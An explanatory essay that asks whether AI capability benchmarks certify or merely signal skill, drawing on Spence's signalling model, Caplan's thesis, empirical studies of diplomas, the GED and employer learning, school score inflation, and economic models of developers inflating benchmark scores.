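# Do AI capability benchmarks certify skills or only signal them?

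## What does it mean to certify a skill, and what does it mean to signal one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AI developers use benchmarks to compare models and publish the scores when they release a new one. Buyers, researchers and governments treat those scores as evidence of what the model can do. Economists have a similar but much older dispute over whether schooling makes people more productive or mostly shows employers who was already productive. For AI, the questions are whether a high score means that a model can do other work of the same kind, and whether training towards the benchmark gave it that ability.

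*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six language models that anyone can download. The largest scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools. It outscored four other downloadable models from about the same time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

Suppose a company wants a model to handle its invoices using tools that aren't in the benchmark. The K2 Team trained its model on tool use, which may have made it better with tools in general, including the company's. Or the model may already have been capable, in which case the benchmark only revealed the ability. Or the training may have fitted the model to the way such benchmarks word their instructions and check results, in which case it wouldn't help with the company's invoices. Any of these could produce the same score of 65.3, and most real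 scores probably reflect a mixture.

### What goes into a benchmark, and into a model

In the simplest benchmarks, each task is a question with a stored answer, and the score is the percentage the model gets right. Benchmarks for agents (models that act over many steps, running commands or browsing the web) need more parts. The K2 Team's coding tasks have the usual ones: a past version of a software project, an instruction to change it, a sandbox (a sealed-off computer where the model can run code), and a verifier that checks whether the model succeeded. The verifier has to fail the unchanged project and pass a known correct solution, which a script can check. It is harder to make sure that the task is solvable and that a broken sandbox isn't causing the model to fail, so the team also uses a language model as a judge.

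The K2 Team built those tasks for training, but an exam for coding agents has the same parts. This is one reason it is hard to tell whether a model has learned to do the work or only to pass the exam.

Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific writing. The largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion. Many developers add a shorter middle stage, mid-training, on more carefully chosen text. Post-training follows the first pass over general text. It includes practice on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts graded tasks and each update makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, according to the *International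 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They also choose among versions. The K2 Team trained five specialists from one starting point, merged them into a single model, tested it, and then trained it on a last round of worked examples to address the gaps the tests exposed.

Benchmarks influence even the first stage of training. The K2 Team compared three candidate mixes of pretraining data by their scores on 13 benchmarks. In trial models of 1.5 billion parameters, a mix heavy in instruction-style examples had the highest mean score, 40.5 against 36.6 for a mix heavy in web text. When the team extrapolated to a model of 31 billion parameters, the web-heavy mix had the higher predicted mean, 57.4 against 55.1, and this prediction helped the team decide to use it.

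### Schooling as an investment

The economist Gary Becker gave the classic statement of human capital theory, the view that education builds skills. In *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), he first distinguished activities whose benefits come later from those whose benefits come mainly now. On-the-job training raises future earnings, a new sailboat gives present enjoyment, and a college education supposedly does both. In *Human Capital*, a later essay for general readers, he counts schooling, training courses and medical care as capital in the full sense because they raise earnings or improve health over much of a person's life. This capital is unusual only in that it cannot be separated from its owner, as a factory can.

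Jacob Mincer extended the theory, and Autor's MIT lecture note *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* derives Mincer's main result. Let w(0) be the yearly wage without an extra year of school, w(1) the wage with it, and r the interest rate. Suppose that people live forever and schools charge no fees. Someone who starts work now has lifetime earnings worth w(0)(1 + r)/r today. Someone who studies first gives up a year's pay and then earns w(1) every year after, which is worth w(1)/r today. Everyone would study if that were worth more, and no one would if it were worth less, so the two amounts must be equal. That gives w(1)/w(0) = 1 + r. A year of school should therefore raise pay by about the interest rate, which is roughly in line with the measured American return that Autor puts at 5 to 10 percent over the past century.

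However, a wage gap does not show what made graduates more productive. Becker recalls that when the earnings advantage of American college graduates fell in the 1970s, from almost 60 percent to under 50, some people began to question whether education raised productivity or only supplied credentials. By 1997 the advantage had passed 75 percent, and the talk of "overeducated Americans" had vanished. The larger wage gap alone did not justify dropping the doubt about credentials, because employers will pay more for graduates as long as graduates are more productive, whatever made them so.

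### Spence's model

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how schooling could raise wages without raising productivity. In the model, an employer cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, and perhaps not for some time afterwards, so hiring is a gamble. The employer can observe other facts about each applicant. Spence calls the ones an applicant cannot change, such as age, indices, and the ones an applicant can change at a cost, such as education, signals. A benchmark score is a signal in this sense, since a developer can spend money to raise it.

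A signal can distinguish good applicants from poor ones only if getting it is less of a burden for the good ones, counting time and tedium as well as money. If the burden were the same for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and look alike.

In Spence's example, workers in Group I produce 1 and workers in Group II produce 2. Getting y units of schooling costs a Group I worker y, and a Group II worker only y/2. The schooling teaches nothing of use on the job. The employer guesses that anyone with at least y* units belongs to Group II, and so offers 2 to applicants at or above y* and 1 to everyone else. Nobody then has a reason to buy any amount other than zero or exactly y*, because anything in between, or beyond, costs more and pays no more. Each worker weighs those two options:

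- Group I stays out of school if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.
- Group II goes to school if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

When y* lies between 1 and 2, both conditions hold. Everyone with the schooling produces 2 and everyone without it produces 1, as the employer guessed, so the wages can stay as they are. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. The table shows each group's pay at these starting wages, after subtracting the cost of schooling, for one threshold inside the range, one below it and one above it.

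| y* | Group I, with schooling | Group II, with schooling | Either group, without | Who attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | Group II only |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | No one |

Outside the range the guess fails, and the employer has to revise the wages. Suppose the two groups are equal in size. With y* at 0.4, the employer pays everyone 2, finds that workers produce an average of 1.5, and cuts the wage for schooled workers to 1.5. Both groups still attend, because Group I keeps 1.1 after costs and Group II keeps 1.3, against 1 for staying out. This outcome is stable, even though the employer learns nothing from a credential that everyone has, because any worker who skipped it would be worse off. Spence concluded that job prerequisites can persist even though they "convey no information". With y* at 3, nobody attends. The employer finds that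 unschooled workers average 1.5, pays them all 1.5, and has no schooled applicants against whom to test the original guess.

If Group I makes up a share q of the population, everyone attending is stable when y* < 1 − q, and no one attending is stable when y* > 2q. With equal groups, thresholds between 0.5 and 1 satisfy neither condition. At a wage of 1.5, Group I drops out. The schooled workers who remain all produce 2, so employers bid their wage back up to 2, and Group I returns. The outcome can also depend on expectations. At y* = 1.5, the separating outcome is possible, but so is the one where no one attends. If the employer starts by paying 1.5 to people without schooling, Group II has no reason to give that up for a net 1.25.

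### Why "only a signal" does not mean worthless

An effective signal in Spence's sense carries information by definition, although people who call a credential "only a signal" often mean that it is empty. In his separating case at y* = 1.5, schooling has no effect on productivity, yet the employer can correctly infer every worker's productivity from the diploma. Similarly, a student may pass a course and promptly forget the content, but as a review in Reason points out, the pass is still a useful indicator of intelligence and conscientiousness.

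Signalling can leave both groups worse off. When the threshold y* is 1.5, Group II ends up with 1.25 and Group I with 1, whereas both would have had 1.5 if nobody had signalled. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 takes more effort but sorts people no better. Spence accepted, however, that putting the right people in the right jobs has social value of its own.

A credential is worthless if anybody can get it on the same terms. Test skill is whatever raises the score on one test without raising performance elsewhere. Schooling in Spence's example seems to fit that description, but it is still informative because only the more productive workers find it worth the trouble. Pure test skill isn't informative even in that way. If a developer can buy a leaked answer sheet that adds twenty points, and the sheet costs the same whether the model is good or bad, the twenty points show only that the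 developer bought the sheet. An argument about whether scores reflect built skill or signalled skill can easily overlook this case, where they reflect neither.

On the signalling account, a benchmark score reveals capability that a model would have had without preparation for that particular benchmark, because more capable models can earn the score with less effort or expense. The baseline is not an untrained model, because a model has no capability before training, whereas students bring ability with them to school. Spence limited his account to markets with many signallers who each appear too rarely to have reason to build a reputation for honest signals. A handful of AI companies, by contrast, release models repeatedly. A company with misleading scores may lose its buyers' trust the next time it releases a model, a restraint that Spence's job applicants do not face.

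### Caplan's thesis

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Case against Education* (2018) that the primary function of education is to certify intelligence, work ethic and conformity, not to improve skill. In *My Interview with Princeton University Press*, he says a diamond's value can be raised by an expert who cuts it or by a reputable appraiser who vouches for its existing quality. He accepts that schools do both, but attributes at least half of education's career benefits to signalling. A review for the Cato Institute quotes a firmer estimate from the book, 80 percent of education's effect on earnings and employment. It also quotes his comparison of subsidised schooling to a concert where everyone stands up for a better view, which works for one person but not for the whole audience. Caplan makes an exception for reading, writing and arithmetic and for some vocational and professional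 courses. He thinks signalling has a substantial total benefit to society, but that adding more of it has roughly none, because employers would know just as much about workers if everyone had one degree fewer. McPherson, in a review also titled *The Case against Education*, objects that Caplan defines skills narrowly. This matters for the 80 percent estimate because a narrower definition of skill leaves more of education's effect for signalling to explain. Economists have had to use evidence from schools to settle the proportions.

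In Caplan's diamond example, an honest appraisal predicts the stone's quality without improving it. A benchmark score could likewise predict a model's performance at work even if preparing for the benchmark had built no ability. Conversely, Spence remarks that if education is very productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may cease to work as a signal. Practice for a benchmark might similarly make every model better at real work but raise them all to nearly the same score, so that a buyer could learn little from the scores about which model to choose.

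### Skill that carries over and skill that does not

Transferable capability is ability that also shows on tasks and in settings outside the benchmark. The K2 Team found a small, clear case of a learned habit that did not transfer. In one set of 2.3 million coding practice sessions, the project was always in a folder named /workspace, and the model learned to look there. In evaluations where the project was somewhere else and the task did not state the location, the model used twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40 percent. The team fixed the problem by varying the folders. Nobody had meant to game a test, and much of what the model had learned about coding may well have carried over. But the habit would have helped on any benchmark that used /workspace, even though it hurt performance elsewhere.

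Test skill is stage-specific if it loses its value when that test is replaced. Suppose a pupil has to pass a school's entrance exam, then its leaving exam, then university finals, to get a job. If she discovers that the entrance exam always repeats a question from three years before, that helps her get into the school but doesn't help her with the leaving exam, which has other quirks. Arithmetic helps in every exam and in the job. If pupils mostly learn quirks, they have to start over at each stage, and a long record of exam success leaves them with little that an employer can use. Someone who has passed every exam has still shown a knack for picking up new quirks quickly, and an employer might reasonably pay for that. Spence thought his model would fit selective admissions as well as hiring.

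Something similar happens between the stages of AI training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a search for a mid-training recipe that would improve results after post-training. The researchers scored their models right after mid-training on intermediate measures, such as keeping track of the state of a file, and those scores improved. But the scores did not track the results after post-training closely enough to guide the choice of recipe, so the researchers also put the models through the full post-training pipeline and judged them by the results. This does not show that the early gains were useless, because post-training may have supplied the same abilities to models that lacked them.

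### What a certificate requires

Caplan uses "certify" to describe his appraiser's signaling, but relying on an AI model requires a stricter definition. A certificate is a result strong enough to justify relying on a model for stated tasks, at a stated level, under stated conditions. A signal may only change how likely it seems that the model can do those tasks, which is often enough to decide which model to try first. The computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo makes a similar distinction between a benchmark as a compass and a benchmark as a certificate. A certificate doesn't depend on how the model acquired its ability, as long as the ability is there when the user needs it.

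In Spence's separating equilibrium, the diploma would count as a certificate because it identifies each worker's productivity exactly. He warned that this precision depends on a special feature of the example, in which the cost of schooling corresponds perfectly to productivity. If costs also vary at random, employers can no longer distinguish perfectly among workers. He added that a characteristic may be a signal for some types of job but not others, because its cost may fall with one kind of ability and be unrelated to another. The largest K2 model leads its four downloadable rivals on Toolathlon-Verified, but the K2 Team names expert-level scientific reasoning as the model's main gap.

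For the company with the invoices, a score of 65.3 might be a good reason to shortlist the model. A certificate would have to establish how often the model completes invoice tasks with the company's own tools, how bad its errors are when it fails, and whether those figures hold under the conditions in which staff would use it.

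## How did economists tell skill from signal in schools?

Higher pay for graduates fits both theories, so economists looked for cases where the theories make different predictions. Some compared people who had the same skills but different credentials. Others followed workers for years to see whether pay still depended on the credential once employers had watched them work. Researchers who studied testing checked whether rising exam scores meant that pupils had learned more.

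### Extra pay for finishing

A student who leaves college one course short of a degree has learned nearly as much as one who graduates, but the graduate typically earns much more. Economists call this pay gap a diploma effect, or sheepskin effect. *Ability Bias, Diploma Signaling, or Human Capital?* (Kejriwal, Li and Totty, 2025) reports that Caplan's survey of the research found premiums of 3 to 27 percent for a high school diploma and 24 to 58 percent for a college one. Caplan took this as evidence that signalling accounts for roughly 40 percent of the return to high school and 60 percent of the return to college.

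That reading assumes that graduates and near-graduates differ only in whether they have the degree. Huntington-Klein (2018), in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, showed how the same pattern could come from learning. He simulated a million students who all start with the same ability. Each learns a random amount every year, and every year the university fails the weakest tenth. Employers pay each person the average ability of everyone with the same amount of schooling. Pay then rises by 28 percent with the second year, 31 percent with the third and 115 percent with the fourth, which brings the degree. Nobody has any prior advantage to signal. The jump appears because those who leave early learned the least, while the graduates include all the best learners.

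In *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, Clark and Martorell (2014) avoided this problem by using exams that students had to pass to get a diploma. Students who barely pass are about as skilled as those who barely fail, so any gap in their later pay should come from the diploma itself. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In the working paper, Martorell and Clark (2010) linked education and earnings records from Florida and Texas and found that the diploma had little effect on pay. They could rule out a premium of 8 percent in each state, and anything above 5 or 6 percent with the two combined. The raw pay gap between people with and without diplomas was larger than that, as were earlier estimates that adjusted for other differences.

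This is the cleanest of the diploma studies, but it covers only students near the pass mark, who are among the weakest in their year. Employers also can't reward a diploma they never check for. And the students who narrowly passed and those who narrowly failed had all stayed in school long enough to sit the exam, so employers may already have drawn the same favourable conclusion about both groups. Years of attendance could therefore be a valuable signal even if the diploma is worthless.

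### The GED

Americans who leave high school early can take the GED (General Educational Development) tests to earn a credential officially equivalent to a diploma. In 1990 states set different pass marks, so a dropout could earn the GED in one state with scores that would have failed in another. Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, compared the earnings, five years later, of dropouts who passed with such scores and dropouts who failed with them. They used dropouts with higher scores, who would have passed in either state, to adjust for general pay differences between states. The credential raised the earnings of young white dropouts by 10 to 19 percent. For young dropouts from minority groups, they found no statistically significant effect.

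The people compared had the same scores, so the gain for white dropouts is hard to explain by what they had learned before the test. But the GED may have got some of them into jobs or courses where they learned more. Clark and Martorell's result may differ because dropouts have little else to show an employer.

Heckman and Rubinstein (2001), in *The Importance of Noncognitive Skills*, found that GED holders did about as well on tests of cognitive skill as ordinary high school graduates who didn't go on to college, but earned much less. They also earned less than other dropouts with similar test scores. Heckman and Rubinstein attributed the lower earnings to a lack of traits such as persistence and reliability, which a person needs to finish school but not to pass the GED. They called the credential a mixed signal because it shows that its holder is brighter than most dropouts but also quit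 school.

The two findings are compatible. Tyler and colleagues compared people who had all taken the tests, whereas Heckman and Rubinstein compared GED holders with dropouts in general, many of whom never took them. The second comparison is more troubling for anyone who relies on test scores. The GED measured academic skill fairly well but still predicted earnings poorly, because earnings also depended on things the tests left out.

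### How quickly employers find out

An employer who hires on credentials can correct mistakes later by watching how the worker performs. Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, tested for this learning with the NLSY79, a US survey that has followed people born between 1957 and 1964 through their careers. The survey includes scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a measure of cognitive skill that the researchers could see and employers generally could not. Altonji and Pierret found that as workers gained experience, their pay came to depend less on schooling and more on their test scores, which is what we would expect if employers start by guessing from schooling and then learn how skilled each worker is.

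Lange (2007), in *The Speed of Employer Learning*, put a number on the process. Suppose an employer's estimate of a worker is a weighted average of the first guess, based on schooling, and the worker's record so far. After t years the weight on the first guess is

θ(t) = (1 − κ) / (1 − κ + tκ)

κ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much one year's output reveals about ability. It is the variance in ability that schooling leaves unexplained, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of random ups and downs in output. Ablay and Lange (2022), in *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning*, repeated the estimate with more years of the survey and got a κ of about 0.25. With that κ, the weight on the first guess falls to 75 percent after one year, 50 percent after three years and 25 percent after nine years. In their fitted curves, the premium for a year of schooling starts at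 about 11 percent and falls towards 5.5 percent, while the premium for scoring one standard deviation higher on the hidden test starts near zero and rises towards 16 percent.

Lange used this speed to cap the contribution of signalling. A year of school costs a student roughly a year's pay, as in Mincer's calculation. If employers learn how productive a worker is within a few years, a pay premium based only on the credential won't last long enough to repay that cost. Most of the return to school must then come from a lasting gain in productivity. For discount rates between 3 and 7 percent, the cap on signalling's share of the return ranges from 3 to 26 percent. With κ at 0.14, the slow end of the statistical range, it rises to between 6 and 47 percent.

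How quickly employers learn is uncertain. Ablay and Lange estimated κ from the hidden test scores and, separately, from schooling. For Americans born between 1980 and 1984, the first method implied that employers took about 8 years to halve their initial errors, and the second implied about 15 years. For Norwegian men, the figures were 7 years and 1 year. The two methods should give the same κ if the model is right, so gaps this large suggest that it leaves out something important.

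Habermalz, in *The Speed of Employer Learning and Job Market Signaling Revisited*, showed that if employers never learn everything about a worker, quick learning does not have to mean that signalling has little value. Caplan adds that a worker who gets a good first job through a misleading credential may gain skills there that a better but less credentialed rival never gets the chance to learn. The worker's high pay then lasts, and looks to a researcher like the result of schooling.

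Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2021), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, found a way to estimate the signalling share without assuming what school costs. Between 1960 and 1975, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and municipalities made the change at different times. Some young people therefore stayed in school longer for reasons unrelated to their ability. An employer who knows about the local rule won't take the extra years as a sign of talent and will pay only for what the pupil learned, while an employer who doesn't know will also pay for the apparent talent.

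Aryal and colleagues argued that employers knew when the rule had changed in the central municipality of each labour market, where most of the population lived, but not in the small municipalities around it. In the central municipalities, the wage premium for an extra year of schooling stayed roughly flat over a career. In the outlying ones, it started near 20 percent and fell quickly towards 5.5 percent, as the learning model predicts. The researchers estimated that each year of schooling had a private return of 7.9 percent, 70 percent of which came from higher productivity and the rest from signalling.

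The researchers had no direct evidence of what employers knew, but the pattern over time supports their guess. Their estimate also comes from Norwegian teenagers whom the law kept in school half a century ago, so it may have little bearing on a university degree today.

### Why the estimates disagree

Kejriwal and colleagues made one of the most recent attempts to separate skill from signal, using the same American survey as Lange. They followed people whose schooling and pay both changed over time, and used a statistical model to estimate unmeasured skills whose value to employers can change from year to year. Of the apparent return to schooling, they attributed 47 percent to ability that people had anyway, 39 percent to diplomas and 14 percent to learning. Nearly all of the diploma share came from college degrees, which fits Clark and Martorell's result for high school. Excluding the ability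 share, which is not an effect of schooling, signalling accounts for 74 percent of the rest and skill for 26 percent.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Signalling's share of the return |
|---|---|---|
| Lange | Employer learning, US survey | At most 3 to 26% |
| Aryal and colleagues | School reform, Norway | About 30% |
| Kejriwal and colleagues | Diploma effects, same US survey as Lange | About 74% |
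| Caplan | Review of many kinds of evidence | About 80% |

Huntington-Klein argues that more data won't settle how much of the return to schooling comes from skill and how much from signalling. He accepts that the evidence rules out pure skill-building and pure signalling, but claims that no study can distinguish one mixture of the two from another. To measure the shares, a researcher would have to list everything that schooling changes and that employers reward, then label each item as skill or signal, and most items could be labelled either way.

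His main example is Arteaga's study of a leading Colombian economics and business programme that had cut its required coursework. Graduates who had missed the dropped material earned less, which suggests that the material had made people more productive. But top employers in the area gave applicants written exams on that material, so the graduates may have earned less because they were worse at the job or because they did worse on the exams. To tell which, we would need to know whether the material was useful at work.

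The two theories are also hard to tell apart because both define ability as anything that makes a worker productive, including traits nobody has measured. If schooling doesn't improve measured skills, a defender of human capital theory can say that it improves others. If a cheap test could replace a degree as a signal of intelligence, a defender of signalling can say that the degree also shows conscientiousness. Caplan and the economics blogger Noah Smith had a similar exchange, which Smith quoted in *a follow up on college and signaling* (2015). Caplan called Smith's appeal to benefits that are hard to measure "amorphous" and "evasive", and in the same passage described his own signalling story as "multidimensional".

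Even a study that excludes signalling may produce a result that doesn't apply in other settings. Suppose such a study finds a return of 6 percent. If the full return in that setting is 7 percent, skill explains most of it, but if the full return is 20 percent, skill explains less than a third. Huntington-Klein also cites research that found no link between a teacher's master's degree and the teacher's effectiveness, although many pay scales reward the degree. Those degrees may not improve teaching skill, but that can't be true of all education.

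Later work addresses part of this. Kejriwal and colleagues agree that test scores are poor measures of ability, so they estimate ability from people's pay histories. But they still count the whole diploma effect as signalling, and Huntington-Klein's simulation shows why that is doubtful. The Norwegian design is better because it doesn't require researchers to separate skills from signals one at a time. Where employers know that the law forced pupils to stay in school, the pay difference is an estimate of how much schooling changed productivity, however it did so. Huntington-Klein accepts that such favourable cases exist, but thinks they are too rare and too different from one another to support a general percentage.

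He seems right about the general percentage. A single number for "education" would have to average over Norwegian ninth-graders and American MBAs, and nobody could learn much about either group from it. His objection is weaker against a narrow question about one credential and one outcome. He recommends asking how much schooling changes a person's own pay and how much it changes everyone else's productivity, without using the two theories to explain either effect.

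### When scores rise faster than learning

Wage studies take the credential as given and estimate what it is worth. But in schools where jobs, funding or promotion depend on exam results, scores can rise more than the capability they are meant to measure. Researchers have detected this score inflation by giving pupils a second test.

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard (1991) studied a large American school district that had used one commercial test for years and then replaced it with another. In the first year of the new test, third-graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year. It returned to roughly its earlier level over the next few years. Because the drop could have meant only that the new test was harder or its format unfamiliar, the researchers gave the old test to a sample of classes four years after the district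 had dropped it. These pupils scored about half a school year lower on it than pupils had when it was the official test, even though they did as well on the new test as those earlier pupils had on the old one.

The study is persuasive because the researchers went back to the old test. If pupils had simply become better at mathematics while getting used to the new format, they should still have done well on the old test. Instead, each cohort did well on whichever test its teachers were preparing it for. Much of the apparent gain was therefore skill at a particular test. Some of the shortfall may have come from lower effort, since the results of the researchers' version had no consequences.

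Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared two tests that Chicago pupils took during the same period. From 1996, Chicago held back pupils in certain grades who scored too low on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, and put schools with poor results on probation. Scores on that test rose sharply relative to Chicago's earlier trend and to other large Midwestern cities. Among younger pupils, the policy produced no matching improvement on Illinois's own exam, which carried much lower stakes for Chicago's pupils.

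Jacob then examined the results question by question and concluded that the gains came from skills specific to the Iowa test and from greater effort. Teachers had also moved more pupils into special education and cut back on science and social studies, which didn't count. Effort complicates the comparison, because a pupil who tries harder on the test that matters will score higher on it without knowing more. The two exams also covered somewhat different material, so part of the gap could be real learning that the state exam missed. Even so, the rise in Iowa scores was a poor guide to how much more the younger pupils could do elsewhere.

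IQ tests have a related problem. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), a critique of AI benchmarks, cites research showing that practice and coaching raise people's scores but make the test less predictive of how they do on other tasks. The evidence it cites for the weaker prediction is a 2001 study by te Nijenhuis, Voskuijl and Schijve. Psychologists advise against giving one person the same test too often for this reason.

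Coaching makes a test predict ability less accurately when it raises some people's scores more than others' for reasons unrelated to ability. If it added ten points to everybody's score, the ranking would be unchanged and the test would predict as well as before. But suppose that scores tracked ability perfectly before coaching, and that the gains from coaching vary independently of ability, with half the variance of the original scores. The correlation between score and ability then falls from 1 to about 0.82. A test with inflated scores can therefore still be useful for ranking people, even if it badly overstates how much they have improved.

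### Designs that carry over to AI

As in the district that changed its test, AI researchers can write new questions to the same specification and difficulty as an existing benchmark and see whether models' scores hold up. If scores fall and the new questions really are no harder, part of the original score depended on the particular questions. Koretz and colleagues addressed the possibility that the new test was harder by going back to the old one, and AI researchers can do something similar by running older and newer models on both versions.

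Chicago's state exam served as an audit test. For a language model, the equivalent is another benchmark in the same field that its developer had little reason to prepare for. Differences in effort should matter less than they did with pupils, because a researcher can run the model with the same settings and time limit on both benchmarks. But differences in content matter just as much, so a model may do badly on the audit only because it is weak on topics that the first benchmark left out.

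In studies of employer learning, employers learn how skilled workers are from their record on the job. A company can likewise compare models' benchmark scores with how well they later do its own work. This directly measures predictive validity, or how well the scores predict performance. It can also reveal a gap like the one Heckman and Rubinstein found with the GED, which accurately measured what it covered but did not cover other qualities that jobs required.

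None of these checks shows whether preparing for a test built the ability. That requires knowing how the same pupil or model would have done without the preparation. Economists had to rely on changes in the law or differences in pass marks to estimate this roughly. An AI developer can copy a partly trained model, give only one copy the practice, and test both on work the practice did not include.

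## What should happen to scores when developers have reason to raise them?

Developers run benchmarks partly to find out whether their last round of training worked. They also publish the results, and once other people act on them, developers have a reason to spend money on raising their scores. In Spence's model, scores can still separate capable AI models from weaker ones under this pressure. In a later economic model, which fits AI developers better in some respects, the same pressure can make scores less informative.

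### Who sends the signal and who reads it

In Spence's terms, the developer sends the signal, and the cost is whatever it spends on preparing the model for the test, such as practice data, extra training and staff to study the mistakes. Buyers, investors and regulators receive the signal, and they want different things from it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied signalling theory to the ways developers try to show that their technology benefits society. The paper's point that the same public signal can mean different things to different receivers also applies to benchmarks. A high score in biology might attract a drug company and worry a regulator. Rosenstock also asks how easily someone can fake a signal by sending it without doing what it is supposed to show.

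Developers have commercial reasons to raise their scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a higher leaderboard rank was associated with wider commercial adoption. The paper treats a benchmark made of many datasets as an election, with datasets as voters and models as candidates. In this election, a developer that trains on one of the datasets is bribing a voter. For a given benchmark and set of rival models, the researchers can calculate how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put its model first.

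A developer can also try to change what the benchmark measures. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that when scores affect market access, regulation or reputation, companies gain by steering benchmark design towards what they already do well. They gain more when the stakes are higher and when the design is more open to private influence. The choice of which abilities to include and which failures to leave out can favour one company even if nobody alters a score.

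### Do buyers respond to scores?

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy and had used benchmarks or decided against using them. All 19 interviewees used scores to compare models, but few treated a score as proof of what a model could do. Bad scores counted for more than good ones. A research engineer said a very poor result could be a "hammer blow" to a project, while a good result did not guarantee that anyone would use the model.

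Researchers relied on scores most. One team lead said an academic paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. People building products were warier. One software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product because of a benchmark, and a venture capitalist said public benchmarking had become "like propaganda". Many people in product and policy work built private tests around their own tasks, and one company checked outputs by hand.

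The study had 19 participants, many recruited through professional contacts and referrals, so it can't establish how common these views are. People may also underestimate how much scores influence them. For example, a buyer who carefully tests three models may have heard of those three because of their scores.

A low score might matter more than a high one. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes an experimental market in which buyers can't tell good AI systems from bad ones before committing to them. The good systems all have high measured accuracy, but so do some of the bad ones, which fall short in another respect. Suppose that half of all systems are good and that half of the bad ones have high accuracy. A low score then proves that a system is bad, but a high score only raises the chance that it is good from one half to two thirds.

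Scores also seem to matter in the market, but less than the publicity around them might imply. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can buy access to hundreds of models. They rated each model on an index of eight benchmarks. Across 152 models, each extra point on the index was associated with a price about 3.9 percent higher, and a 20-point lead with roughly double the price. But the index alone explained only 10 percent of the variation in log prices.

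Models that anyone can download cost roughly 90 percent less than closed models with similar scores, but they handled only about a quarter of the text processed on OpenRouter in December 2025. About nine tenths of usage went to models that scored around 60 or less, although the best models scored above 70. For jobs such as translation, many buyers apparently preferred a cheaper model.

These figures don't show that benchmark scores influenced buyers. More capable models may cost more to run, which would raise their prices whether or not anyone looked at a benchmark. Buyers may also have learned from experience which models worked, as employers do with workers. And OpenRouter data can't measure the value of the press coverage or investment a high score brings, which might be worth more to a model's developer than the business it brings from app developers.

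### Where the comparison with schools breaks down

Spence's workers arrive with a fixed productivity, which schooling reveals but doesn't change. Developers, by contrast, create a model's ability, and they may improve it because they want to top a benchmark. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, modelled this as a contest. Each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding, and gains by beating rivals in each. In one example, two developers compete on two capabilities, and each gets four times as much from investing in one as in the other. Each then puts everything into its stronger capability. Everything a developer spends on winning in this model builds capability, so test skill plays no part.

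Raman and colleagues also examined rankings from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Developers improved most in the categories where they were behind. They could have done this by really investing in their weak areas, or by learning what voters in those categories like, which might not help anybody with other work.

The comparison also fails because Spence's workers pay for their own schooling, while a company pays to prepare its model for a benchmark. The company's costs depend on its budget, data and staff as well as on how good the model is. If a more capable model needs less extra training to reach a given score, preparation can still sort models by ability to some extent, as schooling sorts Spence's workers. But a company with plenty of money and benchmark expertise may be able to get a mediocre model to the same score as a smaller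 company's better one.

A buyer has a big advantage over an employer, who may need years to learn how good a worker is. A company with invoices to process could try a model on 200 of them in an afternoon. If the model got 70 percent right and the invoices were typical, its true success rate would probably be between about 64 and 76 percent. The company could also rerun the model next week with different instructions, or run a rival on the same invoices, comparisons that an employer can't make between two job applicants.

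Cheap retesting should limit what a developer can gain from a misleading score, but someone has to check the 200 answers, and many of the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed said that expert checking was expensive. The results also go out of date. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been released by February of that year. Buyers can choose from more than 600 models, and new ones keep arriving, so most buyers have to use public information to decide which few to test.

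### Natural action and gaming ability

Spence's workers differ in only one way that matters, because the more productive ones also find schooling easier. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) lets people differ in two ways. A person's natural action is what they would do if nobody were judging them by it. Their gaming ability is how easily they can do more when somebody is. An observer sees only the final action, which depends on both. As the stakes rise, the observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

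For a benchmark, the natural action is the score a model would get if its developer made no special effort to raise it. On a well-designed benchmark, that score reflects capability. Gaming ability is the developer's ability to raise the score above that level. If the added points don't come with better performance elsewhere, they reflect test skill.

A follow-up paper by Frankel and Kartik (2019), *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, contains a version that can be solved by hand. Suppose a developer's model would naturally score η. The developer can add b points at a cost of b²/(2mγ), where γ is its gaming ability and m is how easy the benchmark is to manipulate. Buyers reward each point of the score by an amount β. The developer therefore chooses b to maximise

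βb − b²/(2mγ)

Another point brings in β and costs b/(mγ), so the developer stops adding points when the two are equal, at b = mβγ. The published score is then

x = η + mβγ

If γ is the same for every developer, they all add the same number of points, and a buyer who understands developers' incentives can subtract them. If γ varies, the buyer can't tell whether a high score comes from a capable model or a developer who is good at gaming benchmarks. The only way to stop the gaming completely in this model is to set β to zero, which would leave the score free of inflation but would also mean that nobody was using it.

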